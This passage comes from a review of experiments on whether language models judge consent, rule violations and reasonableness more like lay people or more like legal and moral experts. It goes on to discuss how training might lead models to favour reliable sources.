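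GPT-4's judgements had by far the highest correlation with people's in this experiment, at 0.68, and Claude 2.1's had the lowest, at −0.01. Yet GPT-4 lacked the pattern the experiment was about, so correlation alone would have been a misleading basis for choosing a model.

### Consent without careful thought

In 2022, Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Roseanna Sommers asked people whether consent is valid when someone is capable of weighing up a decision but agrees without doing so. They used stories about medical treatment, sex and letting the police into one's home. In some versions the character thought carefully before agreeing, in others she could have done so but didn't, and in the rest she was incapable of it.

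People agreed that the careful character had given valid consent, with an average rating of 5.98 out of 7. They gave 6.38 to the character who could have thought carefully but hadn't, and 4.78 to the one who was incapable of doing so. Being able to choose carefully was apparently enough for valid consent, even if the character didn't use that ability. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found that people rated careless consent as significantly more valid than careful consent, but when Almeida and colleagues reanalysed the data, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). It is safer to conclude that people did not consider consent less valid when the character could have thought carefully but hadn't.

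Every model in the analysis rated consent as less valid when the character had not used her capacity than when she had. According to Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, the standard view among philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists is that consent counts only if the person decides autonomously. If an autonomous decision is one that the person has actually thought through, then the models' ratings match the scholars' view rather than the public's.

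Of the eight experiments, this one comes closest to distinguishing the lay hypothesis from the expert one, and its result goes against the lay hypothesis. It is only weak evidence for the expert hypothesis, because no scholars rated the stories. The models' ratings also matched the scholarly view only in direction, and a medical ethicist seems very unlikely to give ratings like either model's. GPT-4's ratings averaged 6.18, higher than people's 5.70, and were on average well above the midpoint of the scale even for characters who were incapable of careful thought. Llama 2's averaged 2.22, and it generally did not accept the consent of capable adults who had thought the matter through.

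Almeida and colleagues measured valid consent by averaging the answers to three questions. People's answers were fairly consistent with each other, but GPT-4's were less consistent and Llama 2's hardly consistent at all, so the average may not measure quite the same thing in a model as in a person.

### New cases and newer models

The high correlations could come from models' memory of the published stories. Two members of the same team examined this possibility with Brian Flanagan, whose rule-breaking experiment they had earlier repeated. For *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) wrote new stories to match the published ones. One original story is about a restaurant with the rule "No Dogs Permitted", meant to stop pets from disturbing customers. One customer brings an unruly dog, which violates both the wording and the purpose. A blind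 man brings a well-trained guide dog, which violates only the wording, and someone else brings a naughty monkey, which violates only the purpose. In the new version, a squawking parrot replaces the monkey.

The participants were 115 people recruited online, who make a better sample of lay people than law students do. Each read either the old or the new stories. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90b judged the same stories, and testing finished by January 2025. None of these models had training data from after May 2024, so none could have seen the new stories. Wording and purpose both affected the judgements of people and of every model, in both the old and the new stories.

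Violating the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points on a seven-point scale in the old stories but by only 2.78 in the new ones, although Nunes and colleagues had predicted equal effects. The effect was also smaller in the new stories for all four models. The models can't have learned this result from a published paper, because the researchers hadn't noticed any difference between the sets when they wrote them. It is therefore some of the best evidence that the models' judgements respond to the same things as people's. The difference was small in people, however, and larger in the models, which had also exaggerated human effects in the earlier experiments.

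The researchers also tried to answer the objection that models' answers vary too little. For each model, they tested ten temperatures and kept the one that brought the spread of its answers closest to people's. The answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still varied only about half as much as people's did.

A second round used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, small models of the kind that courts or companies might run cheaply in bulk. The researchers varied the instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree". The median correlation with people was 0.91, and none was below 0.77. The models did slightly better on the new stories than on the old ones, whereas memorisation should have made them do better on the old ones, although by then the new stories had been online for a while.

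The models resembled people less in their response to time pressure. People who have to answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who have to wait fifteen seconds give more to its wording. Telling a model "you will only have 4 seconds to answer" doesn't reduce its computing time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their answers in the way people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 did the opposite, giving purpose more weight when told to wait. Nunes and colleagues argue that ignoring the instruction is the competent response, since nothing relevant to the rule has changed. That may be right, but it would mean that the competent response on this test differs from the human one.

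The last experiment gave models real extra time by increasing how much they reason before answering. It tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B, all available by early July 2026. A rule's wording and purpose still affected the judgements of all five, and the extra reasoning made no detectable difference for three of them. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of violating the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort (1 would mean that the wording alone determined the judgement), while people rely more on the wording when they have more time.

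These are the most recent models in this line of work, and their results support the lay hypothesis about as well as GPT-4's did in 2023, but they cover only one kind of judgement. The older models did worst on the consent and causation experiments, and nobody has published a comparable repeat of either on 2026 models.

### How long is a reasonable delay?

The law also relies heavily on the word "reasonable", which leaves the answer to whoever applies it. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked roughly 250 people what amount was reasonable for 25 things, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, how many weeks a builder may overrun and how many hours a 12-year-old can be left at home alone. Another 250 gave the ideal amount. The researchers put the same questions, twenty times each, to 26 models from 2024 and 2025, including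 GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3.

They concluded that models broadly track human judgements of reasonableness, and none of the typical answers was absurd. For two questions, on building delays and on how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone reports them, no test distinguished the models' answers from people's. For the other 23, the distributions of answers differed significantly. In 19 cases, either the models or the people also tended to give higher numbers, though usually by a modest amount. In Arbel's experiments on negligence, which used full stories, the models' judgements also moved in the same direction as lay people's.

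Whether this counts as a match depends on how close an answer has to be. The median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation was 10 days among people and 90 among models. A randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time. The models' answers also allowed 12 weeks before a criminal trial, compared with 6 in people's answers, and let employers keep a former employee from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with 6. The share of profits that a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features was 15% in people's answers and 5% in the models'. Patel and colleagues interpret these differences as a tendency of the models to favour governments and companies.

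At least some of these numbers may come from statutes. United States law sets a period of 90 days for deporting someone after a final removal order. On the landlord question, the models almost always answered 24 hours, which is the notice that California and several other states have written into statute. The answers to these two questions are probably in the training data, although Patel and colleagues thought that unlikely for the survey's questions. A lawyer might also give the statutory figure, especially since the instructions asked for "legally reasonable" amounts. The survey included no group of lawyers, so it can't show whether the models' answers were closer to lawyers' answers than to lay people's.

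### Which ordinary people?

Lay people don't all judge alike, so a model could match some of them better than others. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings correlated above 0.93 with those of men, women and every age group. Two groups that each correlate with the model at 0.93 must have a correlation with each other of at least 2 × 0.93² − 1, or about 0.73, and probably much higher. If the groups agreed, the scenarios could hardly show which one the model resembled, so the high correlations are weak evidence that it represents everybody.

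Patel and colleagues compared whole profiles of answers. They rescaled every question so that days, dollars and percentages counted equally, and treated each group's 25 answers as a list of numbers. If a<sub>i</sub> is the model's rescaled answer to question i and b<sub>i</sub> is the group's, the cosine similarity of the two lists is

c = Σa<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> / √(Σa<sub>i</sub>² × Σb<sub>i</sub>²)

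which is 1 when one list is an exact multiple of the other. To estimate it, they repeatedly drew answers at random from the models and from each group.

| Closer group | Similarity | Other group | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 |
| White | 0.702 | Non-white | 0.686 |
| Aged 45 or over | 0.706 | Aged 18 to 44 | 0.691 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 |

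The models were slightly closer to white, male, older and more educated people, with the largest gap, for education, under 0.02. All four differences are statistically significant, but the tests counted thousands of random draws from the answers of about 250 people, which overstates the strength of the evidence. About three-quarters of those people were white, so the average for the smaller non-white group is noisier. Human groups differed reliably on only three of the 25 questions when each was analysed separately. On one of those three, about lawyers' hourly fees for a charity, every family of models was closer to the more educated group.

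A separate study, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), found the same pattern for race and education but not for the rest. It compared models' ratings with those of human annotators on three tasks. The models were closest to white annotators and to college-educated ones. They were equally close to men and women, with average gaps below 0.01. Models with only pretraining were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most of those with further training were closest to the youngest. The average racial gap was also smaller in models with further training, at 0.047 compared with 0.089 for those with only pretraining.

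Age and sex therefore look like poor guides to whom a model resembles, since no pattern has yet been replicated. There is better evidence that models resemble educated people more closely. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues, citing earlier research on political opinions, warned that GPT models over-represent people who are liberal, well paid and highly educated. This makes it harder to choose between the lay and expert hypotheses. Judges and philosophers are highly educated too, so a model that slightly resembles a judge may only resemble educated people in general.

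## Whether moral and legal experts judge differently from everyone else

A model can resemble experts in particular, rather than educated people in general, only if experts judge differently from other educated people. Researchers have looked for such a difference by giving philosophers, lawyers and judges the same cases as other people. Their findings depend partly on whom they count as an expert.

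### What makes someone an expert

Researchers usually recruit experts by their credentials, such as a doctorate in philosophy or a licence to practise law, because these are easy to check. But people also call someone an expert when her judgements are more reliable than other people's, or when others treat her as an authority. In chess all three usually go together, because a player who keeps winning also gains a title and a reputation.

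Experts and lay people can differ on moral questions, including what makes someone a moral expert. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey of philosophers, reports that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it. Most also think that philosophers are better at both analysing and judging moral problems, though they disagree more about judging. Lay people seem to use a different standard. *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020) found that they associate moral experts with a virtuous character, so they might well prefer an honest nurse to a widely published ethicist.

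People disagree about which profession has expertise in law. *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers legal philosophers, practising lawyers and officials such as judges. Many legal philosophers never went to law school, and a good lawyer may never have thought about what law is. Judges have a special claim because, on a view associated with the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, what officials believe and do partly determines what the law is. If a country's judges all treat a certain kind of lease as binding, that helps to make it binding, whereas moral philosophers have no comparable power over what is right.

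### Whether training protects philosophers from bias

Philosophers often test a moral theory by asking whether it gives the intuitively right answer about an imagined case. Experiments have shown that lay people's intuitions about such cases shift with details that shouldn't matter, such as which case they read first. The usual reply, known as the expertise defence, is that these experiments tested the wrong people. On this view, moral philosophers have better judgement than outsiders within their own field, just as mathematicians and lawyers do in theirs.

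Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) pointed out that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be better. The expert hypothesis about language models requires only that philosophers' intuitions differ. Experiments on bias are relevant to both the defence and the hypothesis, because a bias that lay people have and philosophers lack would be a difference between them.

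In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested philosophers, other academics and people outside universities on several kinds of moral case. The best known involves a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, she can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. The researchers counted how many participants gave both acts the same rating.

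| Group | Same rating, switch story first | Same rating, push story first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly to match. People who have just accepted the switch are less likely to go on to accept the push. Philosophers showed this pattern about as much as everyone else, and the results were similar for stories about moral luck and about the difference between harming someone and failing to help.

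The order of the stories even affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who read the switch story first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the push story first.

The philosopher Regina Rini found these results puzzling, because someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember her answer regardless of the order in which she reads two stories. Perhaps the philosophers who were swayed had never formed a settled view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), designed a second experiment partly to check this. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with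 graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. That half spent a median of 98 seconds on the first story, compared with 49 seconds for the rest.

The order effect was no smaller in philosophers than in the other graduates, and the extra reflection didn't detectably reduce it. It was also no smaller in philosophers who said they knew the problem, had a stable opinion about it or were experts on it. Among philosophers who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, but the difference between the two groups' shifts could be due to chance. The effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not recur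 (59% of philosophers endorsed it after one order and 62% after the other).

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read about the options in terms of how many people would be saved, and others in terms of how many would die. A second pair of stories, about a nuclear meltdown, worked the same way. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first story they read was about people being saved, and 79% did when it was about people dying. The figures for the other graduates were 43% and 83%.

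The two groups' answers in the experiment also differed little overall. Philosophers chose the gamble slightly less often and rated the push and the switch as slightly less bad, but being a philosopher explained less than 1% of the variation in either rating. These stories would therefore be poor tests of whether a model judges more like a philosopher or a lay person.

### Replies on behalf of the philosophers

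One reply is that averages reveal little about individuals. The 19-point gap among philosophers in 2012 implies that at least about a fifth would have answered differently if they had read the stories in the other order, but the order might not have affected the rest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman sympathise with this reply and doubt that order would sway Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most famous papers on the trolley problem, but they found no level of expertise at which the effect shrank. Rini doubts that asking philosophers how stable their opinions are settles the matter, since few professionals would want to call their own opinions unstable.

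Another reply is that the participants weren't making a mistake. "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will be, which would make it reasonable to prefer the safe option when the wording is about saving and the gamble when it is about dying. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answered that the wording should then have had the same effect on people's answers to the second story as on their answers to the first, but answers to the second story moved closer to an even split.

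The best evidence that philosophers have an advantage in moral judgement comes from *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2022). They wrote moral stories to test five well-known biases and gave all five stories to moral philosophers and lay people. In one, a shark is heading for five swimmers, and Carl can divert it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Half the participants rated whether Carl should make a noise that would result in the swimmers being saved, and the other half rated whether he should make a noise that would result in the fisherman being killed.

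Across the five stories, the wording affected both groups, and the effect was larger in lay people, but not significantly so. When each story was analysed separately, the wording reliably swayed philosophers only in the disease problem, whereas it swayed lay people in the shark story too. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as an advantage for philosophers, but one too inconsistent to save the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist. Even this may overstate the advantage, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly from each other. The shark result would also not remain significant after correction for the number of stories tested.

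A more promising difference between philosophers and other people has failed to replicate. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that both groups judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it, but the groups shifted in opposite directions. This difference would have been an excellent test of which group a language model resembles. Horvath and Wiegmann found no reliable effect in either group, and another attempt to repeat the result also failed.

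So research has not yet clearly shown that moral philosophers judge these cases in a distinctive way, and they may not even judge them alike. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that personality was related to judgements about free will even among people with verified expertise in that debate.

### Lawyers and the letter of the law

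Legal training seems to change people's answers. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, asked lay people and legal experts in 15 countries whether various acts had broken a rule. Some acts violated the rule's wording but not its purpose, like bringing the guide dog into the restaurant, and others violated its purpose but not its wording. Most people gave more weight to the wording, and the legal experts did so more strongly. The experts were also more inclined to set aside their own moral view of the act. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Research* (2022), a summary from one researcher's laboratory, this held even when the wording and their moral view supported opposite verdicts.

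Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that lawyers stick closely to a rule's wording because people who disagree about morals can still agree on what the rule literally says, which helps them reach the same verdict. They tested the idea with a game in which two players had an incentive to give the same verdict but couldn't communicate. The incentive made players stick more closely to the wording. The studies had 5,794 participants in all. If lay people move towards lawyers' answers when they have a reason to coordinate, part of the difference between the two groups may come from the job lawyers do rather than from their knowledge.

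The two groups differ in degree, because both lean towards the wording. If 70% of lay people and 85% of lawyers said that the guide dog broke the rule (these figures are invented), a researcher could learn almost nothing from a model's single yes about whose judgement it resembled. She would need many cases and a measure of how much the wording and the purpose each counted. The lay people and lawyers would also have to come from the same country, since reliance on the wording varied markedly among the 15 countries.

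### Judges, politics and bad outcomes

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, studied whether people's politics affect how they apply a statute. They tested 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left water containers in the desert had littered. In one version the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and in another for workers building a border fence.

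The public's verdicts varied with their cultural and political values, but the judges' and lawyers' did not. The judges had such values too, since they were as divided as the public over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, so their resistance to bias apparently covered only legal questions. The law students showed nearly as much bias as the public. General education therefore can't easily explain the lawyers' resistance, because law students are well educated too. The result also suggests that, at least on this kind of question, a sample of law students is closer to a lay sample than to an expert one.

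Judges' real votes look less impartial. *Experimental Jurisprudence* describes an analysis by Lee Epstein and colleagues (2018) of 4,644 votes by US Supreme Court justices in 530 free-speech cases. Liberal and conservative justices both appeared to support free speech more when the case suited their own politics. Both findings could hold if legal training restrains judges mainly where the statute gives fairly clear guidance, since the Supreme Court tends to take cases where the law does not. But the data are observational, so other differences between the cases could also explain the votes.

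The severity of an outcome also affects how intentional judges consider an action. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave professional judges a story about a mayor who builds a highway connection despite knowing that it will harm the environment. In one version the animals in the construction zone die, and in the other the work disturbs them temporarily. *Experimental Jurisprudence* reports that the judges considered the mayor's action significantly more intentional when the animals died, much as lay people do in cases like that of the chairman and the environment. Criminal law is supposed to treat intent separately from the severity of the outcome. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde therefore regard the pattern as a bias that the law should try to remove, though others have since disputed this.

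Sympathy can also influence judges. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) found that judges were more willing to cancel credit-card debt from caring for a sick relative than from a spring-break trip. Spamann and Klöhn's experiments, which researchers have since repeated on language models, also suggest that sympathy affects judges' decisions.

### When the textbook stands in for the expert

Researchers have found several other gaps between lay judgement and the law, but most compared lay people's judgements with legal doctrine and did not survey lawyers.

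Consent is the clearest example of a difference between experts and lay people. In one of Roseanna Sommers's (2020) stories, Marvin wants surgery on his ankle only if his insurance will pay for it. His doctor lies and says it will, and Marvin agrees to the surgery. On the standard view in law and moral philosophy, deception about something so important makes consent invalid, but 66% of participants said that Marvin had consented. Sommers found the same pattern in stories about sex, police searches and scientific research. People's acceptance of careless consent also seems to conflict with the standard view, though the models in Almeida and colleagues' experiment did not share it.

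The Model Penal Code, on which many American states base their criminal law, distinguishes between causing harm knowingly, when one is practically certain it will happen, and recklessly, when one disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. But Shen and colleagues (2011) found that Americans eligible for jury service punished the two about equally, even when given the Code's definitions. In contract law, the textbook rule is that an agreement binds once both sides have communicated their assent, but Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015) found that lay people tend to think it binds only later, when the transaction is complete.

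Experts do not always give the textbook answer. A researcher who relied on doctrine would have wrongly predicted that judges ignore the severity of the outcome in the story of the mayor. Textbook answers could also mislead about punishment. In a survey of law professors by Martínez and Tobia (2023), 92% accepted rehabilitation as a justification for punishment and only 40% accepted retribution. When lay people are asked to punish specific crimes, they respond mainly to how serious the offence was, which looks retributive. But lay people also endorse forward-looking aims in the abstract, and abandon them in concrete cases that offend their sense of justice. The professors might do the same if they had to pass sentence.

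### Which cases can separate experts from lay people

The cases most likely to be diagnostic are these:

- Acts that violate a rule's wording but not its purpose, or the reverse. Legal experts rely more on the wording.
- Statutes applied to politically divisive people or groups. The public's verdicts follow their values, and judges' and lawyers' verdicts did not in Kahan's experiment.
- Consent that someone gives because of a lie, or without thinking. Lay people tend to accept it and the standard scholarly view does not, but researchers still need to ask the scholars about the same stories.
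- Harm that someone causes knowingly as opposed to recklessly, and the moment at which a contract becomes binding. Here too, the expert answer so far comes from doctrine.

Other patterns appear in experts and lay people alike, and so are not diagnostic:

- The effect of reading moral cases in a different order, which is about as large in philosophers as in other people.
- The effect of describing the same outcome as lives saved or as deaths, which is also about as large in philosophers.
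- The tendency to call a side effect more intentional when it is worse, which professional judges share.
- An odd pattern in beliefs about law itself. People are readier to agree that the law as enforced *could not* differ much from the law as announced than that it *does not*, although whatever couldn't happen doesn't happen. Donelson and Hannikainen (2020) found this in lawyers too.

Almost everything on the first list is a legal question, so the expert hypothesis is easier to test in law than in morals. Lawyers learn a common body of doctrine, and higher courts can overrule judges who depart from it, which should make their answers more alike. Philosophers learn to defend rival theories, and the PhilPapers survey shows how often they disagree. If half of them rate a lie 2 out of 7 and half rate it 6, their average is 4, the same as for lay people who all rate it 4, so a model could match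 the philosophers' average without resembling them.

Consent may be the best topic for finding moral differences between experts and lay people, because ethicists and legal scholars largely agree on a standard view that lay people seem not to share. A researcher could give Marvin's story to medical ethicists, lawyers, doctors and other graduates. If the ethicists and lawyers judged Marvin's consent invalid and the other graduates judged it valid, the story would distinguish expert from lay judgement in morals as well as in law.

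## How a model could learn to trust expert sources

Almeida and colleagues based their "Expert AI" speculation on the fact that models perform at expert level in many fields. A full argument from that remark to the expert hypothesis needs four premises:

1. Text carries cues to how reliable its source is.
2. Training rewards a model for picking up those cues.
3. When someone asks the model for a judgement, it answers as the reliable sources would, and not as the average source would.
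4. In morals and law, the sources that the cues mark as reliable are experts, whose judgements differ from other people's.

If all four are true, a model should give the expert answer on diagnostic cases. The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Cues to who wrote a text

Text carries cues to its source. An appeal court's judgment reads differently from a forum post, and text with careless spelling often contains factual errors too. It is less obvious that these cues help a model to predict text, which is all that pretraining rewards.

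One way to test whether a model uses information about sources is to tell it where each text came from and see whether it learns faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes doing this by putting each page's web address before its text. In a later test, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to match a model trained without addresses on 100 billion. Labels for a page's educational quality or topic made no noticeable difference.

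Source information helps a model, but experiments with scrambled addresses suggested that the main benefit comes from grouping documents with the same origin. A model can gain from this grouping without learning which groups are more accurate.

### Learning which sources to believe

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training can teach a model to believe one source more than another. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained it further on facts about famous people, replacing each name with a random string. The text consisted of questions and answers (for example, that xyz was a queen) and definitions (for example, that xyz was Cleopatra). Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings.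 Definitions with one tag always fitted the questions and answers, while definitions with the other always contradicted them.

In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings, some with each tag, but no questions and answers about them. When the researchers then asked about the people these strings stood for, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags meant nothing to begin with, so the model must have learned the difference between them in the first stage. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for using what it had learned.

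The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When the tags were uninformative, the model treated them alike. When they predicted accuracy correctly 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the tag for reliable sources more readily than true definitions with the tag for unreliable ones.

These effects were small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. Oddly, on direct questions about who a string referred to, the model did better with definitions that had a third, unfamiliar tag than with those that had the reliable tag. Perhaps it had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, but the researchers could not explain the result, and it did not recur when they merged the two stages.

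They offered a partial explanation for the main effect. Training on a piece of text slightly adjusts the model's parameters. After the first stage, the adjustment for a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the adjustment for the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead explains such results as the model inferring which source is reliable. Either explanation would work for the expert hypothesis.

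Real text has no such tags, and no source is right about everything. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that if accurate sources share features such as a formal style, a model could still treat them as one "truthful persona" and apply what it learns about them on one subject to another.

They tested this on Alpaca, an early open chatbot, with questions that invite popular misconceptions. Alpaca answered 39% truthfully. This rose to 74% after further training on true answers to other questions from the same set, and fell to 10% after training on false answers instead. The training and test questions concerned unrelated facts, so Alpaca could not have learned the test answers from the training. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, which suggests that practice at answering questions was not the cause either.

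However, "no" is often the correct answer in that set, so a model could score higher by learning to say it more often. On a second set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so the evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic by invented authors, in which each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The model then predicted that a truthful author would also be truthful about a symbol that had never appeared with that author. In the other version, each author was right about a different set of symbols. The model no longer generalised clearly, and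 it even predicted that the most truthful of the new authors would be wrong. A truthful persona therefore seems to form only if sources that are right about one thing tend to be right about others.

### Style and agreement with the majority

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied which cues models use when texts conflict. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory biographies in different styles. After training Llama 2 7B on both, they checked which version it assigned a higher probability.

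| Styles in conflict | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 64% |
| Newspaper or social media | 61% |
| Scientific report or novel | 62% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59% |
| Good or poor spelling | 60% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50% |

The model favoured formal writing, and in tests on Pythia models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media. But the last row fits poorly with the expert hypothesis, because a model that gives newspapers and scientific reports equal weight has learned to favour educated prose, which both columnists and law professors write.

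Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style because texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, they added further biographies without a named source, which backed one group's version or the other's. The model favoured neither group when both had equal backing, but when one had more, it favoured that group's claims even about people for whom neither version had backing. By changing how often sources agreed with the rest of the data, the researchers could create new preferences and cancel or reverse old ones.

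This is a sensible way to learn about birthplaces, where the majority is usually right. On a moral question that divides the public from experts, it could favour the public, who far outnumber experts. The outcome would depend on who wrote most of the text about that question. Lawyers probably wrote most of the text on how contracts are formed, but surely not most of the text on lying to a friend.

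Later work casts doubt on how much a source's credentials matter. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that all support a false fact. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous, credible ones had no strong effect on how strongly the models believed the fact, and neither did removing every sign of credibility. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the fact directly. However, all the documents supported the same fact, and credibility should matter most when sources conflict.

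### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A model might also come to favour the truth without any cues to the source, simply because true statements fit together and errors don't. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

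share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false<sub>i</sub>)]

The sum covers every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed one false rule, it was 49%, and it stayed at about 50% in models with up to 3 billion parameters. One false rule, built differently from the others, did slightly worse than the correct one. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the solutions and the correct one in 40%, the model preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons.

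When lay people disagree with experts, their answers look more like the result of a false rule than like random errors. Most of them thought Marvin's consent was valid even though his doctor had lied to him, and they answered similarly in Sommers's other stories. If Krestnikov's result holds for moral text, training a model only to predict text would not make it reject their view. His models were tiny, though, and their training text did not show which solutions came from a good source. He makes no claims about commercial models.

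### Filtering the training text

Developers also choose between sources before training starts. They usually remove duplicates and junk from web text, and many use a classifier to select pages that resemble writing they consider good. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept web pages that resembled a curated collection. It then repeated Wikipedia several times in training but used less than half of the filtered web text.

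Filtering the training data is a simpler way to get expert-like answers, because the model need not learn to trust experts. If the developer removes many of the non-expert sources, a model that imitates its average source will sound more expert. But such filters select for features like clear prose and educational value, so a well-written newspaper column about a scandal would pass as easily as an article in an ethics journal. Filtering is therefore more likely to make a model resemble educated people in general than experts, and models do seem to resemble educated people slightly more than others.

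### Whose answer the model gives

A model could learn exactly which sources are reliable and still not answer as they would. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of whatever comes next, and on a conspiracy website that is usually another conspiracy theory. One can picture the model's answer as a weighted average over the kinds of source that might be writing:

P(answer | question) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | question) × P(answer | s, question)

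Here s is a kind of source. The formula weights each kind by the probability that such a source would be writing at this point, and does not include the source's reliability.

Take Marvin's case again, in which 66% of lay people said that he had consented. Suppose that only 10% of medical ethicists would agree, and that the question's wording implies an 80% probability of a lay writer and a 20% probability of an ethicist. (All these figures except the 66% are invented.) The probability of the model answering that Marvin had consented would then be 0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 55%. If the question were worded like an exam question in medical ethics, so that the weights were reversed, the figure would fall to about 21%, even though the model had learned nothing new.

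A user's short question may give the model little information about what kind of text it is reading. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with source labels were worse than ordinary models at inferring this from short prompts, although they did well with longer ones.

Models do not always rely on good sources, even when explicitly told to. *The SMeL Test* (2025) tested whether models could ignore the less reliable of two texts when summarising them. In a comparison where Reuters was the reliable source, the other text influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% of those by GPT-4o and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a language model that graded them.

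Something other than prediction must therefore make the model favour its better sources, most likely post-training. The arithmetic experiment suggests why this might be easy. Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false answer from the small model's internal activity, whichever kind of author it was imitating. If larger models work the same way, post-training only has to make them select the expert's answer, which they already represent.

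### What post-training rewards

Much then depends on who decides which answers to reward. If lay people rate the answers, the model should move towards the lay view wherever raters reward verdicts they agree with. But the philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that irrelevant features such as length and style often sway people who choose between two pieces of moral reasoning. Lay raters could therefore teach a model to sound like an expert without reaching an expert's verdicts. Their response to style might also explain why training on ratings did not bring GPT-3.5 closer to lay people on Nie and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

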